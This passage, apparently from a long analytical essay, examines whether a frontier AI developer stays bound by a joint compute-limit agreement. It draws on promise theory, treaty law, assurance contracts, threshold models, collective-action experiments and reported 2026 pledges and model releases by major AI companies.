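Owens (2016) explains in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* that a promise also rules out acting on certain reasons. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend should not weigh a better invitation, but may consider an injury. If the injury is serious enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds. If the injury is minor, and staying is justified only when the better invitation is counted too, staying still wrongs the friend. For J, extra profit is like the better invitation, and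 a dangerous flaw in a model already in use is like the injury.

J's belief that it is in the surplus case seems closer to the invitation. The ten signed partly so that none of them would act on its own estimate of whether the others needed it to comply. A promise that left each developer free to act on that estimate would give the others very little assurance.

K is also bound if it signs, because a promise binds whoever makes it, regardless of their size. But Owens notes that some genuine obligations are trivial because they protect unimportant interests. K would wrong the others only slightly by exceeding the limit.

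Margaret Gilbert proposes that an agreement is a joint decision rather than an exchange of promises. On her view, the decision commits all the parties at the same moment, and none can cancel it alone. She compares it to a lock that opens only when every party turns its own key. In an example from *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Gilbert thinks Jane is no longer bound once Mike fails to walk the dog, whereas an exchange of promises would still bind her.

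J's change of mind is then only one of the ten consents needed to end the commitment. Gilbert (2015) argues in *Joint Commitment* that each party also has the standing to demand that the others conform and to rebuke any that do not. A party can have that standing without being justified in using it. The other nine could demand that J cancel an urgent safety repair, for example, but they might be quite wrong to do so.

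### To whom J owes its compliance

The nine other signatories are the clearest candidates for recipients of J's promise. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which exists only if the recipient accepts it or at least does not refuse it. The nine accepted J's commitment by signing the same text. A government that hosted the negotiations could also accept it.

The public cannot easily accept or refuse a promise. One suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that parents who promise a young child a good education can accept the promise on the child's behalf, because they are already responsible for the child. A government might similarly accept J's promise for its citizens, though hardly for people in other countries. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath binds the person who swears it without being owed to anyone in particular. If he is right, a developer that publicly swore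 to keep to the limit could be bound even though nobody could accept the oath.

Who can release J depends on who is owed its compliance. Suppose that by June all ten developers regret the limit and agree to drop it. If each owed compliance only to the other nine, nobody has grounds for complaint, but if they also owed it to a government, they need that government's consent. All ten might profit from ending the limit early, so the people it protects have good reason to want a government's consent to be required.

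A company's internal policy is an even weaker commitment. Thomas Hobbes held that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself. A board that can amend its own policy is in much the same position, unless publishing the policy gave outsiders an assurance they could rely on.

### Press statements and voluntary accords

In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by saying publicly that it would stop its nuclear tests in the atmosphere. French leaders had made the statements, some of them at press conferences, after Australia and New Zealand sued France over the tests. The court held that the statements were binding even though no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. The textbook chapter *Treaties* rejects the ruling, arguing that France did not intend to make a legally binding promise.

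Both sides of that dispute look to what the speaker meant to undertake, which is also a sensible test for a company. A developer that announces "we will not train above this level before January" has made a commitment. When Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals did, it was forecasting its own conduct. Outsiders can fairly criticise a company for an insincere forecast, but they have a weaker claim to hold it to a forecast than to a commitment.

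A company can also discourage people from relying on what it announces. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei, in his November essay, calls the 14-day wait an experiment and warns that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". On Scanlon's account, a statement creates little obligation if it gives people little assurance.

A voluntary accord, such as the White House Accord, can be a promise even if no court would enforce it, just as friends can be bound by what they agree over dinner. Most philosophers think an accord does not bind a developer that signed under threat, because coercion cancels the obligation. Gilbert disagrees, because someone with a gun to her head can still decide to sign, and Gilbert thinks a joint decision creates obligations however it came about. Even if Gilbert is right, a coerced signatory may have other reasons that outweigh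 those obligations.

A pause might also break antitrust law. Hugo Grotius held that no promise can oblige anyone to do what is "in itself unlawful". Owens suspects that Grotius meant acts that are wrong by their nature, such as cannibalism. Holding back a training run does not seem wrong in that way, so on this reading J's promise could still bind it morally even if the law gave it a strong reason not to keep it. J would then owe the others an explanation, and perhaps amends for any losses they suffered by relying on the promise.

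### When others break the agreement

Suppose one of the other nine developers trains above the limit in March. If the agreement is a set of separate promises, each of the ten developers has made one to each of the others. The breach might release J from its promise to the offender, but J still owes compliance to the other eight. Even after three developers have breached and the agreement has certainly failed, J would still owe the remaining six compliance that achieves nothing, until they released it.

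Gilbert's theory has the opposite difficulty. She holds that when a joint commitment is broken, it is broken for everyone. If the March breach has this effect, it frees nine developers whose continued compliance would have been more than enough. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) offers a rival account, in which each party promises because she believes that she will promise if and only if the other does. This explains how the promises arise, but it does not obviously settle which of them survive a breach.

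States have worked out more detailed rules for treaties. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, and article 27 bars them from citing their internal law to excuse a failure to perform. By analogy, a board's decision to amend company policy would hardly excuse a developer from keeping to a joint agreement.

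Article 18 covers the time between signing and the treaty's entry into force. A state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. Suppose the ten developers sign in October and the limit starts in January. In December, J rushes to train a model with far more compute than the limit will allow. J has broken no rule in force, but it has produced the kind of model that the agreement was supposed to delay. By analogy with article 18, J could train the model after announcing that it was withdrawing, but not while the others still counted on it to keep to the agreement.

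Article 60 deals with material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. If one of several parties commits such a breach, the others can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty in its relations with the offender. But any innocent party may suspend its own obligations toward all the others if the treaty is of a kind where one breach "radically changes the position of every party". The International Law Commission, which drafted the convention, gave disarmament treaties as its example.

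Whether a compute limit is such an agreement depends on what each party stood to gain from it. If the aim is a safer year and eight of the ten developers are enough to achieve it, one breach changes little. If each developer mainly wanted to avoid falling behind, even one breach may change the position completely. A developer with a large lead over the offender has less to fear than one that was level with it.

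The developers can settle this in the treaty itself, since article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach. They could write that everyone stays bound until auditors have confirmed a third breach. Article 60 also improves on Gilbert's rule by letting the innocent parties decide together whether to carry on, because the treaty remains in force unless they act. The offender does not get this choice, so if J trains first and three others follow, J cannot excuse its run by pointing to the collapse it helped cause.

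### The end of the INF Treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own.

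The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after accusing Russia of violating it. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

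Because the INF Treaty had only two parties, a real Russian breach would defeat its purpose whatever the United States did. The United States still did not treat its accusation of a breach as immediately releasing it from the treaty. A developer that suspects a rival has a similar reason to wait, because its evidence may be wrong. If two developers have trained above the limit and J wrongly believes that a third has, J's own run above the limit becomes the third breach and makes the agreement fail.

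The American case also shows how hard it is to tell a response to a breach from an excuse for leaving. The Trump administration had also complained that the treaty left China, which never joined, free to build the missiles it banned. A developer that wanted to escape a limit for commercial reasons could likewise welcome a rival's breach. Its stated reason would be easier to believe if there were evidence that it had pressed the rival to return to the limit and offered it time to do so.

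### Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

J could avoid much of this dispute by stating its condition when it signs. The wording decides in which cases J is bound.

| J pledges to comply if | Futile case | Pivotal case | Surplus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| At least five others do | Bound if five or six comply | Bound | Bound |
| Exactly seven others do | Free | Bound | Free |
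| At least seven others do | Free | Bound | Bound |
| All nine others do | Free | Free | Bound only if all nine comply |

A condition of five makes J hold back in some years that are already lost, and a condition of nine releases J when it is pivotal. A condition of "at least seven" avoids both problems.

The "exactly seven" pledge never requires J to make a sacrifice that changes nothing. But if all ten developers make that pledge, it doesn't determine which two may train, and it leaves no margin for a secret breach.

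The "at least seven" condition has a different problem if all ten developers make the pledge. All ten keep it if everyone complies, but also if nobody does, since each developer then sees no others complying and is free to train. Gilbert notes this problem with promises of the form "I will if you will", since two people who exchange them have no reason to act until one has some reason to think the other will.

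An assurance contract gets developers started because it depends first on signatures, which everyone can see. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they collect money only if enough people pledge by a deadline. For a compute limit, an assurance contract could work in four steps.

1. The contract states how many developers must sign, and by what date.
2. Each developer signs and places a deposit with an independent body. Nobody has to hold back yet.
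3. If enough sign in time, all of them become bound on the same day.
4. If too few sign, the contract lapses and the deposits go back.

If a contract takes effect only once enough developers have signed, none has to go first or risk holding back alone because too few joined. But signatories may later breach, so the contract also needs to specify when the others remain bound. For example, if ten developers must all sign for it to start, and each remains bound while at least seven others comply, two can breach and the other eight will still be bound.

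The deposit gives each signatory a further reason to comply. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) studies contracts under which a signatory that defects loses something that nobody else receives. In his example, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. They then sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. A prisoner who confesses now serves six years instead of one if the other stays silent, and eleven instead of ten if the other also confesses, so both stay silent and neither serves the extra time.

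If exceeding the limit is worth $2 billion to J, J should comply if exceeding it would forfeit a slightly larger deposit. Fligler shows that if the contract takes effect only when every player signs, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other choice serves a player better whatever the others do. J loses nothing by signing if someone else refuses, and its signature secures everyone's restraint if all the others have signed.

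But this rule lets any developer block the contract by refusing to sign. If the contract needed only eight signatures, no single developer could block it, but signing would no longer always be the best choice. Once eight others had signed, J would do better to stay out, because it would get a safer year without limiting its own training.

Developers face a similar choice about the condition for staying in. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) analyse players who commit in advance to how they will react to one another in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*. An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with every player's commitment. In games where each contribution benefits everyone but is a net loss to the contributor, they recommend promising to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. A player who does this never does worse than its safest choice would guarantee,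 and full cooperation remains possible. A player who refuses to contribute gains nothing, because the others' contributions also fall to zero.

When developers can only comply or not comply, the average rounds down to non-compliance unless all nine others comply. The recommended commitment is therefore the strict pledge, under which one defector releases everyone. This pledge has an advantage that isn't shown in the table. If the other nine have made it and will detect any breach, J can't train at their expense, because its own run would end their restraint. J's compliance then changes the outcome, so the surplus case doesn't arise. The condition of seven protects the year against two reckless or mistaken developers, but it can be exploited by two who calculate that the others will still comply.

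A condition of nine therefore works better when rivals would break the limit only if they could profit from the others' restraint, but seven is better if some might break it anyway. Because a single reckless developer would destroy an agreement that requires nine, seven seems the safer choice for frontier AI, with deposits to discourage developers who would break the limit for profit.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that when several outcomes fit the commitments, each player judges the commitments by the outcome it likes best. This assumption sets aside the possibility that everyone trains. In their proposed system, a computer program would collect the commitments and deposits, find an outcome that fits and carry it out. The program can hold J's money, but someone would still have to inspect the data centres to find out whether J has trained a large model in secret.

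### What J still owes in the futile case

Suppose auditors confirm that three developers have trained above the limit. J pledged to comply if at least seven others did, and that pledge no longer requires it to stay within the limit. But six others may still be complying, and J signed an agreement with them.

J owes those six notice before it trains. Otherwise they might keep holding back for months while J overtook them. With notice, they can release J, start training too or propose something else. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must normally notify the others and give them at least three months to object. Three months is a quarter of the length of the developers' agreement, so they would need a shorter period, perhaps a few weeks. J should also show its evidence of the three breaches, since its release depends on them.

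J should also keep its records open to the auditors. The limit's failure gives J a reason to train, but it doesn't justify hiding what J is training. The six need to know how far J has gone before they decide what to do, and any new agreement would need a reliable record of how far everyone had gone.

The convention also requires states to avoid acts that would obstruct the resumption of a suspended treaty. This is a demanding standard for AI developers, who cannot discard what they learn from a training run the way a country can scrap a missile. If the three offenders trained at twice the agreed level, J could propose that level as a new limit and stay below it while the others replied. A run at ten times the old level would make any new limit much harder to agree on. J need not wait indefinitely, but it should give the proposal a fair chance before starting a run that would defeat it.

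None of this obliges J to keep to the original limit for the rest of the year, unless it promised more than the agreement required. If J told the public that it would not train above that limit whatever its competitors did, their breaches do not release it. J might still be justified in breaking that promise, for instance if keeping it would leave the most careless developer far ahead. But on Owens's account, even a justified breach could wrong the people J made the promise to.

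## Whether one developer's restraint moves the others

J owes the six remaining developers notice because they may want to respond to what it does. How developers respond to J matters in other cases too, but the arguments so far have mostly treated the other nine developers' choices as fixed. If some of the nine keep to the limit only because J does, J can be pivotal in a year that looks like a surplus case. Compliance that looks futile may also change the outcome if some of them would hold back once J did.

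Even a modest reaction from the other developers greatly changes J's calculation. Suppose each of the nine is 99% likely to comply as long as J does. If J's breach would not affect them, it lowers the chance of success by only about 0.3 percentage points, which is the p of the earlier formula. But if each would be only 90% likely to comply after seeing J breach, the chance that at least eight of the nine comply is about 77%, and J's breach lowers the chance of success by more than 22 points. J should then comply if success is worth at least about 4.4 times what J gives up, instead of about 300 times.

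### How one choice can spread

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard model of such reactions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow, although the crowd would be almost the same.

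Developers may also have their own thresholds for how many others must comply before they will. Suppose four of the ten need 0, 1, 2 and 3 others, and the remaining six need 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. J is one of the two that need five. If each developer follows its threshold, the first four comply and the process stops, well short of the eight the agreement requires. J seems to be in the futile case, since its compliance would bring the total only to five. But if J complies anyway, the other developer that needs five will join, then the one that needs six, and so on until all ten comply.

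The same agreement can collapse if one developer breaches it. If all ten are complying and J trains, the developer that complies only if nine others do sees only eight, so it trains too. The developer that needs eight others then does the same, and so on until only four are complying again. J's breach caused this collapse even though J appeared to be in the surplus case.

Other personal thresholds give a different result. If the other nine have all made the "at least seven" pledge, J's breach does not change what any of them does.

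Developers also face limits that Granovetter's crowd doesn't. A developer can't undo a training run after seeing J hold back, so restraint has to spread before the large runs start. A secret run by J prompts nobody to follow until someone discovers it, because rivals can react only to what they see. J must also guess its rivals' thresholds, and a rival that hopes to profit from J's restraint has good reason to overstate its willingness to join. If the others count how many companies hold back, K's restraint influences them as much as J's does, but if they count compute, they will hardly notice it.

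### Groups that can start without everyone

In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how large a group must be before its members gain by cooperating even if nobody outside it does. If the safer year in the worked case is worth $5 billion to each developer and compliance costs $2 billion, the smallest such group is eight, because a smaller one achieves nothing.

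If the agreement has no threshold, the group can be smaller. Suppose each developer's compliance is worth $500 million to every developer, including itself. Five compliers each receive $2.5 billion of benefit for the $2 billion they spend on complying, while four only break even. If J leaves a group of five and the other four keep complying, J receives $2 billion of benefit at no cost. But the four no longer gain by complying, and if they stop, J receives nothing. J should therefore stay if it expects its departure to make them stop. If all ten were complying, the other nine would each still be $2.5 billion ahead after J left, so J would have less reason to expect them to stop.

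In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther call a group a tipping set if every outsider does better by joining an agreement once the group's members have joined. Their earlier work on airline security illustrates the idea. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines. Screening therefore protects it better when the others screen too, and a few large airlines may make screening worthwhile for the rest by doing it themselves.

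One developer's restraint moves the others only if joining becomes more attractive as others join. A compute limit with a threshold of eight meets that condition only until the eighth developer joins. In the worked case, J loses $2 billion by complying if fewer than seven others comply, and gains $3 billion if exactly seven do. If eight or nine others comply, J loses $2 billion again, because it would have had the safer year anyway. Seven committed developers can therefore bring in an eighth but not all three of the rest, and each of the three would prefer one of the others to be the eighth.

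### Experiments on joint targets

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, tested whether people cooperate when failure would be a disaster for everyone. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

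A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. If nobody paid, each student facing a 90% risk could expect to keep only €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups facing that risk reached the target. One of ten succeeded when the risk was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. The five groups that failed at 90% had raised €113 on average. With another €7, a group at that average would have kept its remaining €120, instead of an expected €13 or so.

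People who argue that J is free to train expect the others to step in once they see that the outcome depends on them. These groups saw the contributions after every round, and half of them still fell short. But with only ten groups at each level of risk, the true success rate at 90% risk could be well above or below half.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how much groups of ten people knew about the number of contributions needed to avoid a large loss. Some groups knew they needed 150. Others knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. In all groups, members could propose a group total and pledge their own contributions before making them. Most groups that knew the exact number reached it. The other groups contributed so much less that they were almost sure to suffer the loss, and their members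 tended to contribute less than they had pledged.

In the earlier result, where each rival was 99% reliable, uncertainty about the threshold made J much more likely to be pivotal. But if uncertainty also makes the rivals unreliable, the agreement may fall so far short of the threshold that it would fail even if J complied. Agreeing on a precise target, even a somewhat arbitrary one, may therefore do more to secure compliance than telling everyone that they might be needed.

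Another approach is to design the arrangement so that its success depends on every contributor. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983), gave $5 to each person in groups of seven. Everyone in a group received a $10 bonus if at least three of them, or five in some groups, gave up their $5. Every group that could talk beforehand earned the bonus. These groups usually named exactly as many contributors as they needed, for example by lot, so each person named knew that the bonus depended on them.

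If ten developers named eight of the group in this way, none of the eight could say that its compliance was unnecessary, but the group would lose the safety margin that the other two provide. Ten developers have a 93% chance of success when each is 90% reliable. To match that, being named would have to make each of the eight about 99.1% reliable.

Contact can also help people avoid doing more than a shared target requires. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, Chessa, Chessa and colleagues (2026) had 94 pairs sort virtual rubbish and rewarded both partners if together they recycled enough. Pairs that first met briefly as avatars did not recycle more than the others, but they earned more overall because they wasted less effort beyond the target. In an agreement where a secret breach is possible, such extra effort might be a sensible reserve.

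*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on whether a committed minority can change a group's convention. In online groups of 20 to 30 people, pairs earned money when they chose the same name for a face, and each group settled on one name. The researchers then added participants who always used a different name. When these participants made up about a quarter of the group or more, everyone else switched to their name. Smaller minorities failed, including some that were only one or two people short.

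Centola's figure of a quarter almost certainly does not carry over to restraint among developers. People in Centola's groups wanted to match one another, whereas a developer whose rivals hold back may earn more by doing the opposite. The figure is more relevant to shared conventions, such as the measure developers use to report capability, where each gains by using the same one as the others.

The other experiments resemble the developers' situation more closely, and their groups were about the right size. But the players were equals, played for modest sums and could count every contribution. Frontier developers differ in size, answer to investors and can hide a training run. They also have lawyers, auditors and years of dealings with one another, which may make cooperation easier. These studies are good evidence that groups fail at tasks in their common interest and that clear targets and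 talking help, but J can't use them to estimate how likely a rival is to follow its example.

### How treaties set the number that must join

Treaties often set a participation threshold for taking effect, as an assurance contract does.

| Treaty | Needed before it takes effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | At least 11 ratifications, by states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | In force from January 1989 |
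| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | At least 55 parties with 55% of emissions | In force less than eleven months after adoption |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by all 44 named states with nuclear reactors | Not in force, with nine still missing in 2025 |

A threshold based on shares makes large participants harder to replace. Suppose a compute agreement needs developers with 80% of frontier compute, and J has 25% of it. The agreement cannot start without J, even if all nine others sign. If the rule counted only companies, J would not be needed. But these thresholds usually apply only to the start. The Paris Agreement stayed in force when the United States left in 2020, although American emissions had helped it take effect. If developers want J to remain essential, they have to include a condition for the agreement to stay in force as well as one for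 it to start.

Requiring everyone to join removes the surplus case, but it gives each hold-out a veto. If each of the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty were 95% likely to do so, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. With ten developers, the chance that all would join would be 60%, compared with 99% if only eight had to. A hold-out can also demand concessions in return for joining, or point to another state that has not ratified. Pakistan has long tied its decision on the test ban to India's.

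However, a treaty can influence conduct without taking effect. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test in the following 25 years. The states that refrained did so without waiting for all 44 ratifications the treaty needed to take effect. They probably gave up less by stopping than J would by pausing, since the established nuclear powers had already tested many weapons and could maintain them without explosions.

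The Montreal Protocol also gave outsiders a reason to join by restricting trade in the controlled substances with states that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this made joining more attractive as membership grew, as Heal and Kunreuther's mechanism requires. A compute agreement could have a similar effect if its members controlled chips, cloud services or customers that outsiders needed. J's signature would then help attract others, even if its restraint did not make the year any safer.

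### What models of an AI race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early formal model of how AI developers react to one another. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the team with the highest score wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, which is also the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

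Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without inviting the second team to overtake it is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

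In this model, J's restraint can reduce the danger even if J would never have won. If J is second and falls back until the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk drops to 40%. But if the third team was only 0.01 behind J, the leader's margin over its closest rival grows only to 0.21, and the risk is still 58%. J's restraint then achieves little unless the third team also holds back.

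A leader cannot slow down by more than its lead without losing first place to a less careful rival. Amodei makes a similar point about countries, writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to the Associated Press, he said in November that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If he is right, a twelve-month limit on American developers alone would use up all of that lead and perhaps more. ABC News reports that he has also argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

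In the model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The teams can't make an agreement, so they can use the information only to judge how much safety to give up. This result may not count against audits under an agreement, because developers could also use them to check that the others were keeping it.

Recent studies differ on which game best describes competition between AI developers. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, in which each side likes mutual cooperation best but will cooperate only if it expects the other to. They used a language model to sort 604 risks from AI among six standard games, and a risk fitted three of them on average. They then tested how language models play these games, so the study offers no evidence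 about how companies behave.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The winner might lose control of what it had built, so each side should prefer joint restraint to winning. Whether this holds depends on how likely the loss of control is. Suppose, using invented figures, that joint restraint is worth 60 to J, and that racing alone is worth 100 if J keeps control and nothing if it does not. If the chance of losing control is 20%, racing alone has an expected value of 80, so J is tempted to race whatever the others do. If the chance is 50%, racing alone is worth only 50, and J prefers restraint if it trusts its rivals to hold back too. Joint restraint becomes the better option for J once the chance exceeds 40%.

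J's restraint is therefore most likely to influence rivals who take the danger seriously. They would rather stop if the others did, and J's restraint removes some of their doubt about whether the others will. But it gives a rival who thinks the risk is slight a better chance of getting ahead.

### What rivals did after September 2026

Public support for slowing down spread quickly. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, according to Berkowitz. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that Altman published a longer statement on Monday, by which time Satya Nadella of Microsoft had backed the slowdown on condition that a handful of entities did not control it.

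The companies were also reacting to the same events, including the summer's security incidents and growing pressure from Congress, so their statements may not have been a cascade of the kind Granovetter describes. Infobae, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had spent the preceding weeks asking legislators whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law. OpenAI was therefore thinking about a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. Amodei probably influenced when his rivals spoke and prompted OpenAI's matching pledge on evaluators, but it is much less clear whether he influenced anyone's training plans.

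An endorsement also commits a company to little. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that none of the companies backing Amodei's proposal had publicly named a forthcoming model that it would delay.

Within days of urging caution, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Mint, *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*). Musk's company had released a new flagship, Grok 4.7, the day before (Sullivan, 2026, *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*). Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* remarked that the releases that week did not look like a pause.

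Google moved fastest, introducing four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Gemini 4 Argon came at the start of October and Gemini 4 Carbon later that month, and Google began rolling out the fourth model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 the same month.

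These releases are weaker evidence against a slowdown than they look. Companies may have trained many of the models before September, so a slower pace of training would affect only later releases. Sullivan adds that many new models are cheaper or more specialised versions of existing ones. By late September, Anthropic was releasing a flagship every 26 days, compared with every 46 days in the first half of the year. OpenAI's interval had grown from 46 days to 51, but the time between entirely new flagships had hardly changed at either company.

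Other evidence suggests that development was speeding up. The Associated Press reports that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers a year, most of it before the pledges, so it doesn't rule out a slower pace since September.

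OpenAI paused in September, as it recalled in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic delayed its next training run and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors about a month after OpenAI's pause, so OpenAI's example could have influenced the decision. But Anthropic attributed the delay to its own need for better security and alignment, and neither company is known to have stopped because the other did.

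An earlier delay is a better test of whether restraint spreads. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. By Sullivan's count, OpenAI released a flagship about every 46 days in the first half of the year. If Anthropic's delay slowed OpenAI's releases, the effect was too small to see in those figures. However, Anthropic was holding back a finished model rather than limiting training, and it had not asked OpenAI to do the same.

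Practices that require less sacrifice seem to spread more easily. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that candidates who accept a job at Anthropic tell the companies they turned down that some responsible practice influenced their choice, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that some candidates give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic's work at the frontier encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. On his view, a developer that wants to influence others should consider the competition it creates as well as the practices they copy.

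J could also influence rivals by showing that restraint costs less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to the Associated Press. Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, a fall would have given other boards a reason not to follow.

A developer's restraint might also influence governments. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like a bid for regulatory capture. A developer that accepted the challenge might win support for a rule that binds everyone. This had not yet happened. On 30 November Hassabis welcomed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but the United States still had no new laws or real enforcement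 eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

From the record, J therefore has little reason to expect that a costly pause would lead rivals to comply in the futile case, especially once three of them have already trained. In the surplus case, J needs to know whether its breach would lead others to leave, but no developer had yet broken a joint limit because none had signed one. The INF Treaty is a worrying precedent, since Russia suspended its obligations soon after the United States did. Even a weak reaction could be enough to justify compliance. If success is worth ten times what J gives up by complying, and each rival is 99% reliable while J complies, J should comply if an open breach would reduce that reliability below about 94%.
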